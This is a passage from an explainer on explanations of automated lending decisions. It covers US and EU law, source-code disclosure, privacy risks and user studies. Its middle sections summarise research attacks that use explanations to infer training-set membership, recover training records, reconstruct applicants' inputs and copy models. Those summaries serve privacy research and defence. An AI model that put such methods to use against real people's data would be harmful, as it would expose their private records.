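A rule that the CFPB published in April 2026 affects what an applicant could do with an explanation. The National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* reports that the rule removes liability for disparate impact from Regulation B. Disparate impact is harm to a protected group from a practice that looks neutral. Under the rule, neutral criteria count as discrimination only if they work as proxies for a protected trait and someone designed or applied them intending to favour or harm people based on that trait. Datta and colleagues' search would find the address check in the loan program, but it would provide no evidence of what the lender intended.

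Some states have their own rules. The National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) describes a Colorado law on automated decisions that is set to take effect on 1 January 2027, though a federal court order temporarily restricts its enforcement. After a bad outcome, consumers can ask for the personal data used in the decision, seek corrections and request a human review. This law, too, concerns the inputs to the decision. Lenders can meet its disclosure duty with their federal notices if those notices also satisfy the state's requirements.

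### What a short list of reasons assumes

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, compare the American notices with counterfactuals, which describe a change that would have led to a different decision. Both pick out only a few features. The principal reasons in a notice justify the decision by naming what counted most against the applicant, including features she can't change. Counterfactuals give advice, so they favour features that are easy to change. A counterfactual could therefore hide that a decision depended largely on race.

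Barocas and colleagues argue that either kind of explanation helps an applicant only under four assumptions. The first is that changing a feature corresponds to something she can do. Suppose a lender tells her that she needs a higher income, and she moves to a better-paid job. Her time in the job drops to zero, and if the model also uses that feature, the lender may refuse her again. If she had waited for a raise instead, a smaller increase might have been enough, because her time in the job would have grown too.

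The second assumption is that the training data can show which changes are comparable. A year in a job might be equivalent to $5,000 of extra income in one lender's data and $10,000 in another's. The two lenders could then recommend different changes to the same person, and neither figure measures how hard the changes would be for her.

Third, the explanation leaves out the applicant's concerns other than the loan. Someone who needs a new job for its health insurance shouldn't stay in her current job just to improve her credit.

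The last assumption is that the model is stable, that a change in a feature always moves the decision in the same direction, and that there are only two outcomes. Lenders regularly retrain their models, so an applicant may follow the advice and find that the rule has changed. Barocas and colleagues mention a proposal to make lenders honour such advice as a promise. A model might also prefer people with two to four years in a job to those with five or more. The loan program has a similar problem, since raising B from 0 to 1 helps an applicant with A = 1 and harms one with A = 0. Real lenders also set an interest rate, so advice on how to get a high-interest loan may be useless to someone who wants a low rate.

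Fixing these problems creates others. To give better advice, a lender would need to know more about the applicant's health, family and plans, which would reduce her privacy. By choosing which features to mention, the lender could also steer her towards the loan that earns it the most. Letting her try out changes herself would avoid both problems, but could reveal the model. In the loan example, eight trials would reveal every decision the program can make.

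Barocas and colleagues recommend that lenders at least be required to disclose how they choose the reasons. The applicant with the invented scorecard could then tell whether "income" meant that she fell short of the typical applicant or of someone who barely passed. Their case rests on reasoning and invented examples, so it shows how the notices can mislead people but not how often this happens. They call for research on what people do with these explanations.

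### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a blog post on the case, reports that her credit score was good. An Austrian court had already found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her the information she was due. The court responsible for enforcing that decision then asked the Court of Justice what the company had to provide.

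According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how. It could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough, because it is not a concise and intelligible explanation. A detailed description of every step isn't enough either, according to datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*.

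The lender could meet much of this duty by telling the refused applicant that it used her income and two facts about her address, and that it would have approved her if B had been 1. It can establish the second point by running the program once with B set to 1, whereas Shapley values don't provide it.

The lender could also send her a formula that gives every decision the program can make. By the Court's reasoning, this would not be enough, even though the formula is complete. A plain-language explanation based on the source code could be enough, for example that the program checks whether the two address facts match and that hers do not. The five training records in her leaf would not show which of her data the program used or how it used them. They are also other people's data, so sending them to her would raise privacy problems.

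Under the Court's ruling, a company that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's protected data must give it to the supervisory authority or a court. That body, not the company, weighs those interests against the right to an explanation and decides how much the person may see, which may not include the algorithm. The Court also held that the GDPR does not permit a rule like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would endanger a business secret.

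*CJEU Clarifies GDPR Rights on Automated Decision Making and Trade Secrets* (2025), a commentary by the law firm Covington, points out that the Court's ruling gave no further detail on how companies should describe "the procedure and principles". A lender could therefore choose a description that is true and easy to follow but leaves out something important. For example, it could tell the applicant only about her low income when the address check would also have refused her.

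### Is publishing the code enough?

The Court rejected the algorithm as an explanation because people would struggle to understand it. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) had argued more broadly in *Accountable Algorithms* that disclosing source code is neither sufficient nor necessary for holding a decision-maker to account.

Publishing the source code isn't sufficient because even an expert may be unable to predict a program's behaviour from its text, and no method can do so for every program. An outsider also can't tell whether the published program is the one that made the decision. With machine learning, much of the decision rule comes from the training data, and a neural network's code contains almost none of that rule.

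It isn't necessary because cryptography can prove some things about a program while keeping it secret. A lender could proceed as follows:

1. Before making any decisions, it publishes a commitment to its program. This is a string of characters that reveals nothing about the program but prevents the lender from swapping it for another later.
2. With each decision, it provides a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the committed program produced this result from the applicant's data without revealing anything else.
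3. The applicant checks the proof. If there is a dispute, a court can order the lender to reveal the program and check that it matches the commitment.

Kroll and colleagues call this guarantee procedural regularity, meaning that the lender chose its rule in advance and applied it to everyone. It would protect an applicant against a lender that invented a rule to refuse her. She would not learn from it that the program compares two facts about addresses, or whether that comparison is fair. Such proofs therefore work best alongside an explanation, as evidence of which program the explanation should describe.

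The EU's AI Act provides for disclosure to regulators instead of the public. Under Article 74, the authority that supervises a high-risk system, a category that includes most credit scoring of individuals, can demand the source code with a reasoned request if two conditions hold:

- it needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and
- it has exhausted testing, auditing and checks based on the provider's data and documents, or these have proved insufficient.

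The same article gives authorities access to the training, validation and test data where their work requires it, without making them try other methods first. A regulator could therefore get the material for a record-based explanation more easily than for a source-based one. The refused applicant gets neither kind of access, but for many high-risk systems, Article 86 entitles people significantly affected by a decision based on the system to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

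An authority would use the code to check requirements that do not yet apply. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

### X's recommendation code

In March 2023, the social network Twitter, now called X, released much of the code that chooses posts for its users. Outsiders could see how the system gathered, filtered and ranked candidate posts. A neural network predicted how likely a user was to react to each post in various ways, and the system multiplied each prediction by a fixed weight and added the results. The company also published a set of these weights, including 13.5 for a reply, 0.5 for a like and −369 for a report.

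Anyone could learn from this that a predicted reply counted as much as 27 predicted likes. But the company withheld the network's trained weights and training data, so outsiders couldn't work out why the network predicted that a particular user would reply to a particular post. They also couldn't confirm that the company was running the code it had published.

In January 2026, X released code for a newer system that relies on a transformer derived from Grok, a language model from its sister company xAI. The transformer learns from users' past behaviour and replaces many of the hand-written rules in the older system. More of the ranking therefore depends on learnt weights, which can't be explained from the source code.

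### The public summary of training content

The AI Act also requires some disclosure about training records. Under Article 53, providers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. This duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

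In the Commission's template, published in July 2025, providers list their main data sources, including large public datasets, licensed material, user data and text collected from the web. For web text, most providers have to name the top 10% of domains, ranked by how much content they collected from each. The summary is meant to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights. A publisher could use it to learn that a provider had collected material from its website.

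A summary like this can't explain a single output, because it covers the whole training set and is the same for every answer. If a model wrongly named Sydney as Australia's capital, the summary might list a news site that had once published an article with the same mistake. It wouldn't show whether the provider had used that article, or whether the model would have answered correctly without it. A researcher would need the training documents to find out, and the Act doesn't require providers to publish them. The refused applicant wouldn't get even a summary, because the duty to publish one doesn't cover a model that only decides loans.

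## What private information do the explanations reveal?

If the lender gave the refused applicant the five training records in her leaf, she would learn about five other people's loan applications. Feature scores can help someone work out who was in the training set, even though they contain no records. An explanation can also disclose facts about the applicant to anyone else who sees it, and reveal details of the model that the lender would rather keep secret.

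### Membership inference

Membership inference means working out whether a given record was in a model's training set. It can do serious harm when everyone in the set shares a private trait. The hospital data in Koh and Liang's experiment covers only diabetic patients, so anyone who learns that a person's record is in it also learns that the person has diabetes.

Models tend to have a lower loss on their training records than on new ones, and many attacks exploit this difference. But calculating the loss requires the correct answers, which an attacker may not have. In their 2019 preprint, Shokri and colleagues tested whether an attacker could use feature scores instead of the loss.

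Their example with one parameter and two training records, x = 1 and x = −1, shows why this might work. The table gives the slope of the output at x = 1, which is in the training set, and at x = 1/2, which isn't.

| Training steps | Slope at x = 1 | Slope at x = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| 1,000 | 0.007 | 0.21 |

Training pushes the decision boundary, where the model switches from one answer to another, away from the training records. The output becomes flat around those records, so the slopes there are small and vary little from one feature to the next. In the 2021 version of the paper, Shokri and colleagues therefore guess that a record was in the training set if the variance of its scores is below a threshold.

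However, a small slope only shows that the record is far from the boundary. At x = 2, which isn't in the training set either, the slope after a thousand steps is almost zero, so this attack would wrongly classify it as a training record. The preprint reports the same problem with real shopping data, where the attack mistook most of the unusual customers for members of the training set.

### Where feature scores revealed membership

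For the 2021 version, Shokri and colleagues attacked neural networks trained on six datasets. Half of the records they tested came from the training set, so guessing whether a record came from it would be right 50% of the time.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Accuracy on training records | Accuracy on new records | Did gradients reveal membership? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | A shopper's customer group | 100% | 75% | Yes |
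| Texas | A hospital patient's main procedure | 98% | 52% | Yes |
| CIFAR-100 | The subject of a photograph | 97% | 29% | No |
| CIFAR-10 | The subject of a photograph | 93% | 53% | No |
| Hospital | Whether a diabetic patient will return | 64% | 61% | No |
| Adult | Whether someone has a high income | 85% | 85% | No |

The Hospital and Adult models did about as well on new records as on old ones, which suggests that they had memorised little. Even attacks that used the loss did no better than guessing on these models. The image models fitted their training data much better than new images, but their gradients varied so much from one image to another that the variance did not show which images were in the training data. The failure of this attack on images is therefore weak evidence that the training data of such models is private.

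The number of features also affects whether gradients reveal a record's membership in the training data. In tests on artificial data with up to about 100 features, the size of the gradients had almost no relation to membership. A relation appeared between 1,000 and 10,000 features, where records are sparse and more of the non-training records lie close to a decision boundary.

Attacks that combined the gradients with the model's probabilities or its loss worked no better than attacks that used the best of these alone. Gradient scores are therefore a greater risk when a company otherwise discloses only the model's decisions. Developers can reduce the risk by keeping the model from memorising its training data. In the preprint, randomly switching off units during training made the attack less accurate before it much reduced the model's accuracy.

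### Are LIME and SmoothGrad safer?

Shokri and colleagues also tried LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the input. Neither helped an attacker do better than guessing. The LIME test was limited because each explanation took several seconds to compute. It covered only Purchase and Texas, with models trained on 1,000 records instead of 10,000. Plain gradients didn't help the attacker on Purchase in this smaller test either, so only the Texas result suggests that LIME is safer than gradients.

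The researchers doubt that this safety is an advantage. Both methods run the model on altered inputs, for which its outputs may not make sense. The researchers argue that if a model has memorised the labels of its training records, an explanation should reflect that. An explanation that doesn't may be private only because it describes the model badly.

Some later attacks have succeeded with these methods. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) surveys 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. In one of these studies, Liu and colleagues (2024) use feature scores to choose which parts of an image to alter, then measure how the model's confidence falls. With seven kinds of scores, including LIME, SHAP and SmoothGrad, the attack identified 2.2% to 3.7% of the training images while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the others. But choosing the parts without any explanation also beat older attacks, so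 the scores account for only some of the improvement.

Counterfactuals can reveal membership too, because they show how far a record is from the decision boundary. In one test on home-equity credit data, an attack identified 5.13% of the training records while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. In several tests on two other datasets, the same kind of attack performed close to random guessing. An average over all records can hide this risk, because an attack that fails on most records may still reveal a few people's membership with high confidence.

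### Records that appear in their own explanations

Record-based explanations disclose training records directly. They also make membership inference simple, because a training record often strongly affects the model's prediction for that same record. If a record appears in its own explanation, it must have been in the training set.

When the line y = θx is fitted to the records (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 6), the most unusual record is the most at risk of being revealed. Suppose an explanation lists only the record whose deletion changes the query's loss the most. For the query (3, 6), this is the third record itself, since deleting it raises the loss from 1.15 to 9. The third record also has the largest effect for the queries (1, 1) and (2, 2), so it appears in all three explanations and the other two records appear in none.

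In the preprint, Shokri and colleagues found that at least 25% of the training records were listed first in their own explanations in each of the three models they tested. The share was about 90% for a support vector machine that compares images by the distance between their pixels, probably because no image is closer to a training image than itself. When the explanation listed five records, the share was 36% for an image network and 64% for a linear model of the hospital data. The method returned no explanation for about 80% of the records that stayed hidden, so staying hidden did not necessarily mean a record was safe.

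For the 2021 version, Shokri and colleagues retrained the models to measure the effects exactly instead of estimating them. Explanations that showed one record exposed 33% of the training records for the hospital data, 16% for the images of dogs and fish, and 10% for the Adult census data. The models were simple, with about 2,000 training records each. The share of records exposed fell as the training set grew, but slowly enough that the number exposed still rose.

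### Who is most exposed?

Both versions compare how often records from different groups come top of their own lists.

| Group | 2019 preprint | 2021 version |
|---|---|---|
| All dog and fish images | 26% | 16% |
| Images with birds | 64% | 64% |
| Lionfish | 9% | 9% |
| All hospital patients | 34% | 33% |
| Patients under ten | 67% | 61% |
| All census records | Not tested | 10% |
| People under 20 | Not tested | 0% |
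| Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders | Not tested | 21% |
| Black Americans | Not tested | 9% |

The birds were in pictures labelled as dogs or fish, such as one of a bird eating a fish. A model can't easily learn the label of such a picture from the other images, so the picture strongly affects the model's prediction for it. Young children were similarly unusual in the hospital data. When the explanation listed five records, every child under ten appeared in their own explanation.

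Belonging to a small group is not enough to put someone at risk. People under 20 made up only 5% of the census data, but almost all of them had low incomes, so the model could predict any one of them from the rest. The results for ethnic minorities were mixed, and in the hospital data the differences between most ethnic groups were small. Shokri and colleagues call these findings preliminary, and some of the groups were tiny. For example, only 15 of the 2,400 pictures showed birds.

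The evidence of a similar pattern for gradient scores was weaker. On the Purchase data, the attack reached its highest accuracies on small customer groups, but the correlation between group size and accuracy was only −0.23.

### Recovering a whole training set

Someone who asks for many explanations can collect more records, but the same few tend to come back. In the preprint, 1,000 random queries, each showing ten records, recovered less than 2% of the dog and fish images and about 3% of the hospital records. Realistic queries recovered much more, as did using each recovered record as a new query. In each training set, 10% to 30% of the records formed one large group that led to one another. In the 2021 version, however, up to 75% of the records were unreachable this way.

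Another attack in the 2021 version chose queries on which the records already found had no influence, so that new records would appear in the explanations. It recovered 1,790 of 1,800 dog and fish images, or 99.4%, but only 4.6% of the census records and 4.0% of the hospital records. The attack can find only about as many records as the model has features. The image model had 2,048 features, while the other two models had just over 100 each.

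Recovering the images took about 2,000 queries per image, or over three million in total. The attack also needs the size of each record's influence and a service that answers any query. A lender could limit the number of queries, but this wouldn't protect the records that appear in the first few explanations.

### What scores reveal about the applicant

An explanation can expose the person whose decision it explains, even if her record was never in the training set. The refused applicant's Shapley values are +1/6 for income and −5/24 for each address fact. Of the eight combinations of features, only the two with high income and differing address facts produce these scores. Anyone who knows the program and sees the scores can work out that her income is high and that Z = 1. From the refusal alone, they could infer only that Z = 1 with a probability of two-thirds.

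An explanation can reveal a sensitive trait even if the trait was removed from the model's inputs. Oksuz and colleagues report that Duddu and Boutet, working with real models, could infer race or sex better from feature scores than from predictions, even when the model had never received the trait.

An attacker can sometimes recover the full input as well. In a linear model with independent features, the Shapley value of feature j is wⱼ × (xⱼ − the average of xⱼ). Someone who knows the Shapley value, the weight and the average can solve for xⱼ. Oksuz and colleagues describe approximate versions of this attack on commercial explanation services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. The attacks worked best for the features that mattered most to the model. A lender should therefore store an applicant's explanation as carefully as her application.

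### Source code, trade secrets and personal data

The loan program's source code reveals the lender's rule, which may be a trade secret. A neural network's source code reveals much less, because the rule is in the weights. Source code doesn't normally include anyone's record, so it mainly reveals information about the company.

Some personal information could still leak. If only one past applicant had reached a leaf of the tree, the leaf's answer would be that person's result. Publishing that the address check is a proxy for ethnicity would let readers infer the ethnicity of anyone whose address details they knew. The figures from the search for proxies could also reveal something about the people in its sample.

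It is unclear how serious these risks are in practice. Oksuz and colleagues have no category for explanations computed from source code. Their closest evidence concerns simple models that companies release to imitate complex ones. In a study by Naretto and colleagues, such an imitation could reveal more than the original model did about which records were in the training data. This suggests that a readable program isn't automatically safe, but an imitation fitted to a model's answers may leak information differently from the model's own code.

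There is much more evidence that feature-based explanations can disclose trade secrets. Thirteen of the 25 studies in the survey try to copy a model. For a linear model, the gradient is the list of weights, so one explanation reveals them all. For a small network that recognised handwritten digits, ten gradient explanations were enough to build a copy with 95% accuracy, compared with 1,000 queries that returned only labels. Other researchers recovered decision trees exactly from counterfactuals. A company that keeps its source code secret could still reveal its rule through detailed explanations.

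### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect what a method releases. Suppose two datasets, X and X′, differ by a single record. A method for producing explanations is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible explanations,

probability of a result in S from X ≤ e^ε × probability of a result in S from X′ + δ

A smaller ε gives more privacy, and δ is a small allowance for failure. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, including a person's record can make any explanation at most 10.5% more likely. An attacker who was 50% sure that the person was in the data could then become at most 52.5% sure.

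Each further explanation can reveal a little more. Ten explanations with ε = 0.1 can add up to ε = 1, which would let the attacker become 73% sure. Whoever runs the system therefore sets a total privacy budget, which the explanations use up.

In *Model Explanations with Differential Privacy*, Patel and colleagues apply this to explanations similar to LIME. Instead of altered copies of the query, their method uses real records. These records often come from the training set, so they need protection too. The basic algorithm works as follows:

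1. Start with any set of feature scores.
2. Calculate how to change the scores to fit the model's answers better.
3. Add random noise to that change and apply it.
4. If the scores have become too large, reduce them to a fixed limit.
5. Repeat a set number of times and release the final scores.

The noise in step 3 has to be large enough to hide the effect of any one record. Patel and colleagues therefore limit how much any one record can affect the change by requiring its weight in the fit to fall quickly enough with its distance from the query. With m records, this limit is proportional to 1/m, so larger datasets need less noise.

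Protecting privacy makes the explanation less accurate. With n features, m records and a privacy parameter ε (smaller values mean stronger privacy), the expected extra error compared with the best linear explanation is at most proportional to √n / (mε), ignoring logarithmic factors. This bound doubles when either ε or m is halved, so a lender with few past cases would have to accept less accurate explanations or weaker privacy.

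A second version of the algorithm reuses earlier explanations to conserve its privacy budget. If a new query is very close to an old one, it returns the old scores without using any more of the budget. Otherwise, it looks for an earlier explanation that fits the new query fairly well and starts from that. Once the budget is used up, it can build further explanations from those already released, without going back to the private records.

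Stopping early also reduces the privacy loss, which grows with the square root of the number of steps. Cutting the steps from 10,000 to 1,000 reduces it by about two-thirds. Patel and colleagues calculate that, for 100 million records, the same cut raises the bound on the error from 0.19 to 0.22.

### What differential privacy leaves exposed

The algorithm mainly protects the records used to compute the explanations and gives only moderate protection to the training set. Protecting the training set properly usually means adding noise during training. Any explanation computed only from the resulting model has the same privacy guarantee, whether it consists of gradient scores or part of the program's text. But Patel and colleagues found that stronger privacy for the model made the explanations worse. The noise makes the model's decision boundaries more random, so the algorithm needs more steps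 and more of its privacy budget to describe them.

Even then, the guarantee doesn't cover the applicant's own features or the lender's trade secrets. Her Shapley values could reveal her income and ethnicity no matter how the lender trained its model.

Simpler defences change the explanation before releasing it. In a 2026 study covered by Oksuz and colleagues, clipping, masking or adding noise to feature scores for images reduced what they revealed about membership by 46% to 95%, while making them at most 3.3% less useful on average. These defences have no mathematical guarantee, and the study did not test whether they also prevent someone from copying the model. Refusing to release explanations isn't a complete defence either, since an attacker can compute some feature scores from the model's predictions. Oksuz and colleagues add that little research yet exists on attacks that use explanations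 of language models.

Record-based explanations are almost entirely incompatible with differential privacy. An explanation that lists only training records can never return a person's record if it isn't in the training set. Under the definition of differential privacy, the probability of returning that record when it is in the set can then be at most e^ε × 0 + δ = δ. Since δ has to be tiny for the guarantee to mean much, a private method could almost never show anyone a real training record.

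## Which explanations help people find faults and decide?

Whether an explanation is worth the resources it takes and its privacy risks depends on what people can do with it. A loan officer might use it to decide whether to follow the model's advice in a particular case, or a developer might use it to find out why the model keeps making the same mistake.

### Deciding with an AI's advice

Ideally, people follow a model's advice when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is called over-reliance. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) tested how two kinds of explanation affect over-reliance.

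They recruited 26 people, most of whom had graduate degrees and experience with machine learning. Half judged from census details whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The other half read online biographies and guessed which of five professions each person had. Each participant first judged 16 cases alone, then the same cases again with a model's prediction. For eight of these they saw LIME scores, and for the other eight they saw two training records, each with the model's prediction and the right answer. The researchers chose the two records most similar to the case, not the two with the most influence on the prediction.

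The model was right about 10 of the 16 cases. It normally did better, but the researchers added errors to see how people would handle them.

| | Income | Profession |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Participants alone | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| Participants with the prediction and LIME | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| Participants with the prediction and similar records | 71.1% | 71.2% |

With similar records, participants did better than either they or the model had done alone, which many earlier studies of AI advice had not found. With LIME explanations, they got more answers right when the model was right but fewer when it was wrong, so their overall accuracy hardly changed.

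Nobody in the study saw a prediction without an explanation, so the over-reliance may have come from the advice itself and not from LIME. The comparison between LIME and similar records doesn't have this problem, but it involves only 13 people per task. Chen, Liao and colleagues call their statistics exploratory, and the gain from similar records on the income task was not quite significant (p = 0.07).

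### Why similar records helped

Participants thought aloud as they worked. They overruled the model mainly because they were already confident of a different answer, disagreed with something in the explanation, or saw a sign that the prediction was unreliable. One participant ignored a prediction about a truck driver because they knew that some truck drivers earn a lot.

Similar records gave a clear sign of unreliability when the model had been wrong about both of them. Participants saw similar records alongside 78 wrong predictions, and the published counts show how often they still reached the right answer:

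| The model's predictions for the two similar records | Cases | Participant's final answer was right |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 23 | 20 |
| One wrong | 22 | 5 |
| Both right | 33 | 9 |

The model never got both of the most similar records wrong when its prediction for the case was right, so this sign raised no false alarms. Much of the benefit probably came from seeing the model's past errors, and a plain warning that it had got both records wrong might have worked as well.

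A loan officer reviewing the refused applicant's case would get less help from similar records. All five records in the applicant's leaf match her exactly, and the tree is wrong about only one of them, the approval. An officer shown two of the five at random would see the approval two times in five.

LIME seemed to interfere with people's own judgement. Some participants who saw highlighted words in a biography read mainly those words, and one complained that the highlights made them "think less". Others rejected a correct prediction over a small objection, such as that occupation should have had a higher weight. When participants had first answered correctly and the model disagreed, they kept their answer in 13 of 31 cases with LIME, compared with 24 of 38 with similar records. LIME did slightly better when participants had first been wrong and the model was right. They switched to the right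 answer in 25 of 35 cases with LIME, compared with 26 of 42 with similar records.

People also learned about the task from the records. One participant first thought a biography described a psychologist, then noticed that it mentioned the same organisation as one of the similar records. The participant worked out that the organisation was connected with teaching and changed their answer to "teacher". A list of weighted words didn't prompt this kind of reasoning.

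Eleven participants said they preferred LIME, 10 preferred similar records and five had no preference. Seven of the 11 who preferred LIME had done better with similar records. People's stated preferences are therefore weak evidence of how much an explanation helps them.

### What people need to know already

*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) collects 32 papers that tested explanations on people. The papers measured three things: whether people could give the right answer, whether they could predict the model's answer, and whether they could tell when the model was wrong. An explanation may help with one of these and not the others. A loan officer mainly needs help giving the right answer, while a refused applicant may care more about predicting the model's answer and telling when it is wrong.

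Chen, Feng and colleagues note that such experiments have had mixed results. They suggest this is because most explanations come from the model alone, and the model's prediction is already its best answer. Someone who knows nothing about the task therefore can't use the explanation to improve on the prediction. Their example is an alien that understands no human language and has to sort articles by topic. If an explanation highlights the word "basketball", the alien can learn that the model will answer "sports", but not whether that answer is right.

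A person can do better by using what they already know, since they may recognise that a feature is irrelevant to the task or pushes the prediction the wrong way. An explanation can also teach them something new. In one dataset of hotel reviews, a model treated the word "Chicago" as a sign that a review was fake. This puzzled people at first, but it makes sense because someone inventing a review is less likely to name a particular street or neighbourhood.

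The argument assumes that the explanation contains only information from the model. The similar records in the 2023 experiment don't fit, because they came with the right answers for real people. Even the alien could learn to distrust the model if it saw the model had been wrong about both similar articles. This may be why the five participants with the lowest accuracy improved with similar records, from 43.8% to 52.5%. However, they would have scored 62.5% by always accepting the model's prediction.

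The choice of records matters too. Chen, Liao and colleagues discuss an experiment by Wang and Yin that found no advantage for examples over feature scores. Wang and Yin showed only examples that the model had classified correctly, so participants couldn't learn from its errors. Kim and colleagues showed prototypes and found less over-reliance than with feature scores. None of the three experiments chose records by their influence on the prediction, so they support showing people past cases, but not the extra work of calculating which cases shaped the model.

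### Finding the records behind a bias

Influence matters more to a developer, who often knows that a prediction is wrong and wants to fix the cause. *Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging* (Pradhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model that predicts a low income for an unmarried woman with a degree. LIME or SHAP might show that her sex and marital status lowered the prediction, but not why the model relies on them. The cause is in the census data, where records of married people give their household's income. More of the married people in the data are men, so men appear to earn more than they do.

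Pradhan and colleagues built a system called Gopher to find such causes. It looks for a group of training records that a few conditions can describe, such as "women under 45", and whose deletion would make the model less biased. One of its measures of bias is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. For the loan program, this difference is 1/2, because it approves half of the people with Z = 0 and nobody with Z = 1. Gopher scores each group of records as follows:

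responsibility = (current bias − bias after deleting the group and retraining) / current bias

score = responsibility / the group's share of the training records

Suppose the lender's past cases are spread evenly over the eight combinations of features, and the lender deletes those with I = 1, A = 1 and B = 0. The only remaining cases with I = 1 and A = 1 are those with B = 1, most of which were approvals. If the new tree still tests I and then A, it therefore approves everyone with I = 1 and A = 1, including the refused applicant. It approves a quarter of people with Z = 1, and the bias falls to 1/4. The deleted group's responsibility is 1/2, and since the group contains an eighth of the records, its score is 4.

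The search builds up descriptions one condition at a time:

1. List every single condition that covers enough of the training records, usually at least 5%.
2. Combine conditions into pairs, then threes and so on, dropping any group that becomes too small.
3. Keep a longer description only if its estimated responsibility is higher than that of both shorter descriptions it came from.
4. Rank the groups by score and skip any that overlap too much with a group already chosen.

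On a small credit dataset, descriptions with up to four conditions produced 13,625 candidate groups of records. Gopher estimates the effect of deleting each group with a second-order version of influence functions, which corrects for the way records in a group affect one another. In tests on the credit data, this estimate was closer to the results of retraining than the sum of the estimated effects of deleting each record separately.

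The credit data covers 1,000 German bank customers, and a logistic regression trained on it favoured older people. Deleting the records of women aged 45 or over, 5% of the total, reduced the bias by 55.2%. Deleting those of men aged 45 or over who had repaid all their loans properly, 6.25% of the total, reduced it by 35.8%. In the data on 72,548 New York police stops, the model predicted whether officers would frisk someone. Deleting the top group, a much larger 16.9% of the records, reduced racial bias by 25.6%.

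Deleting records can reduce bias even when the records are accurate. The older women in the German data may have been good customers, in which case the lender would be discarding accurate information. Deleting the group in the loan example halves the bias whether or not the past refusals were fair. A developer can use Gopher's list to decide which records to check, but has to find out separately how the lender collected and labelled them.

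Gopher's ranking can also miss an important cause. In the census data, deleting the records of married people, about 47% of the total, would remove nearly all of the bias, but this group was missing from the top three. Pradhan and colleagues say its score was low. A more likely reason is that the ranking uses estimated effects, which they found were much too low for the neural network in this test. Removing nearly 100% of the bias with 47% of the records gives a score of about 2, while the actual effects of the top three groups give scores of at most 1.8.

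Gopher can suggest changes to records as well as deletions. In the German data, changing the older women's records to describe men under 45 reduced the bias by 42.0%. Such a suggestion can help a developer see which features of a group matter, but applying it would put false information in the training set.

In another test, Pradhan and colleagues added records designed to make the model less fair. Standard software for finding unusual records detected none of them, because they looked like the rest of the data. When the researchers instead clustered similar training records and ranked the clusters by estimated influence, the top two clusters contained almost 70% of the added records.

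### Records for and against a prediction

Gopher explains a pattern across many decisions, while Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024), in *AIDE*, use influential records to explain a single one. Their method sorts records by their label and by whether they helped or hurt the prediction:

- **Support:** the record has the predicted label and helped the prediction.
- **Support by contrast:** it has the other label but still helped.
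- **Oppose:** it has the other label and counted against the prediction.
- **Oppose by contrast:** it has the predicted label but counted against the prediction.

In the refused applicant's leaf, the four refusals support the decision and the approval opposes it.

AIDE first keeps only the records with unusually large influence, then picks a few that are similar to the query but not too similar to one another. When explaining text messages, Nematov and colleagues gave similarity a weight of 0.8 and influence a weight of 0.2. This prevents a few odd records from appearing in every explanation, as they often do when a method ranks records by influence alone.

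AIDE shows different groups of records depending on what the user wants to know. For a prediction that looks correct, it shows the two supporting groups. For an ambiguous case, it shows records that support and oppose the prediction, and for a wrong prediction, all four groups.

In one example, a model mistook a photograph of a fish for a dog. The images that supported this prediction showed dogs with people, and those that opposed it showed fish with people. Images of fish without people supported it by contrast. Together, these images suggested that the model had learnt to treat people as a sign of a dog. The researchers then looked at other misclassified fish and found people in those photographs too.

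Nematov and colleagues also planted rules in a set of text messages to see whether AIDE would find them. For one rule, they added 110 messages in French and labelled 88 of them as spam. When AIDE explained new French messages, 99% of the supporting records followed the rule, compared with 93% for ordinary influence functions. For a second rule, they labelled most short messages containing a question mark as spam, and the figures were 88% and 52%.

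The researchers then showed examples of AIDE's explanations to 33 volunteers, from master's students to professors. 31 agreed that the explanation of a correct prediction had helped them understand it, compared with 26 for a wrong prediction and 24 for an ambiguous one. The volunteers saw no other method, because the researchers worried that they would guess which one they were supposed to prefer. They also didn't have to find a fault or predict what the model would do. Most people who preferred LIME in the 2023 experiment had done better without it, so these ratings don't establish that AIDE helps people find errors. Asking volunteers to name the cause of an error would be a more convincing test, and it would also make them less likely to guess the preferred answer.

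### What developers asked for

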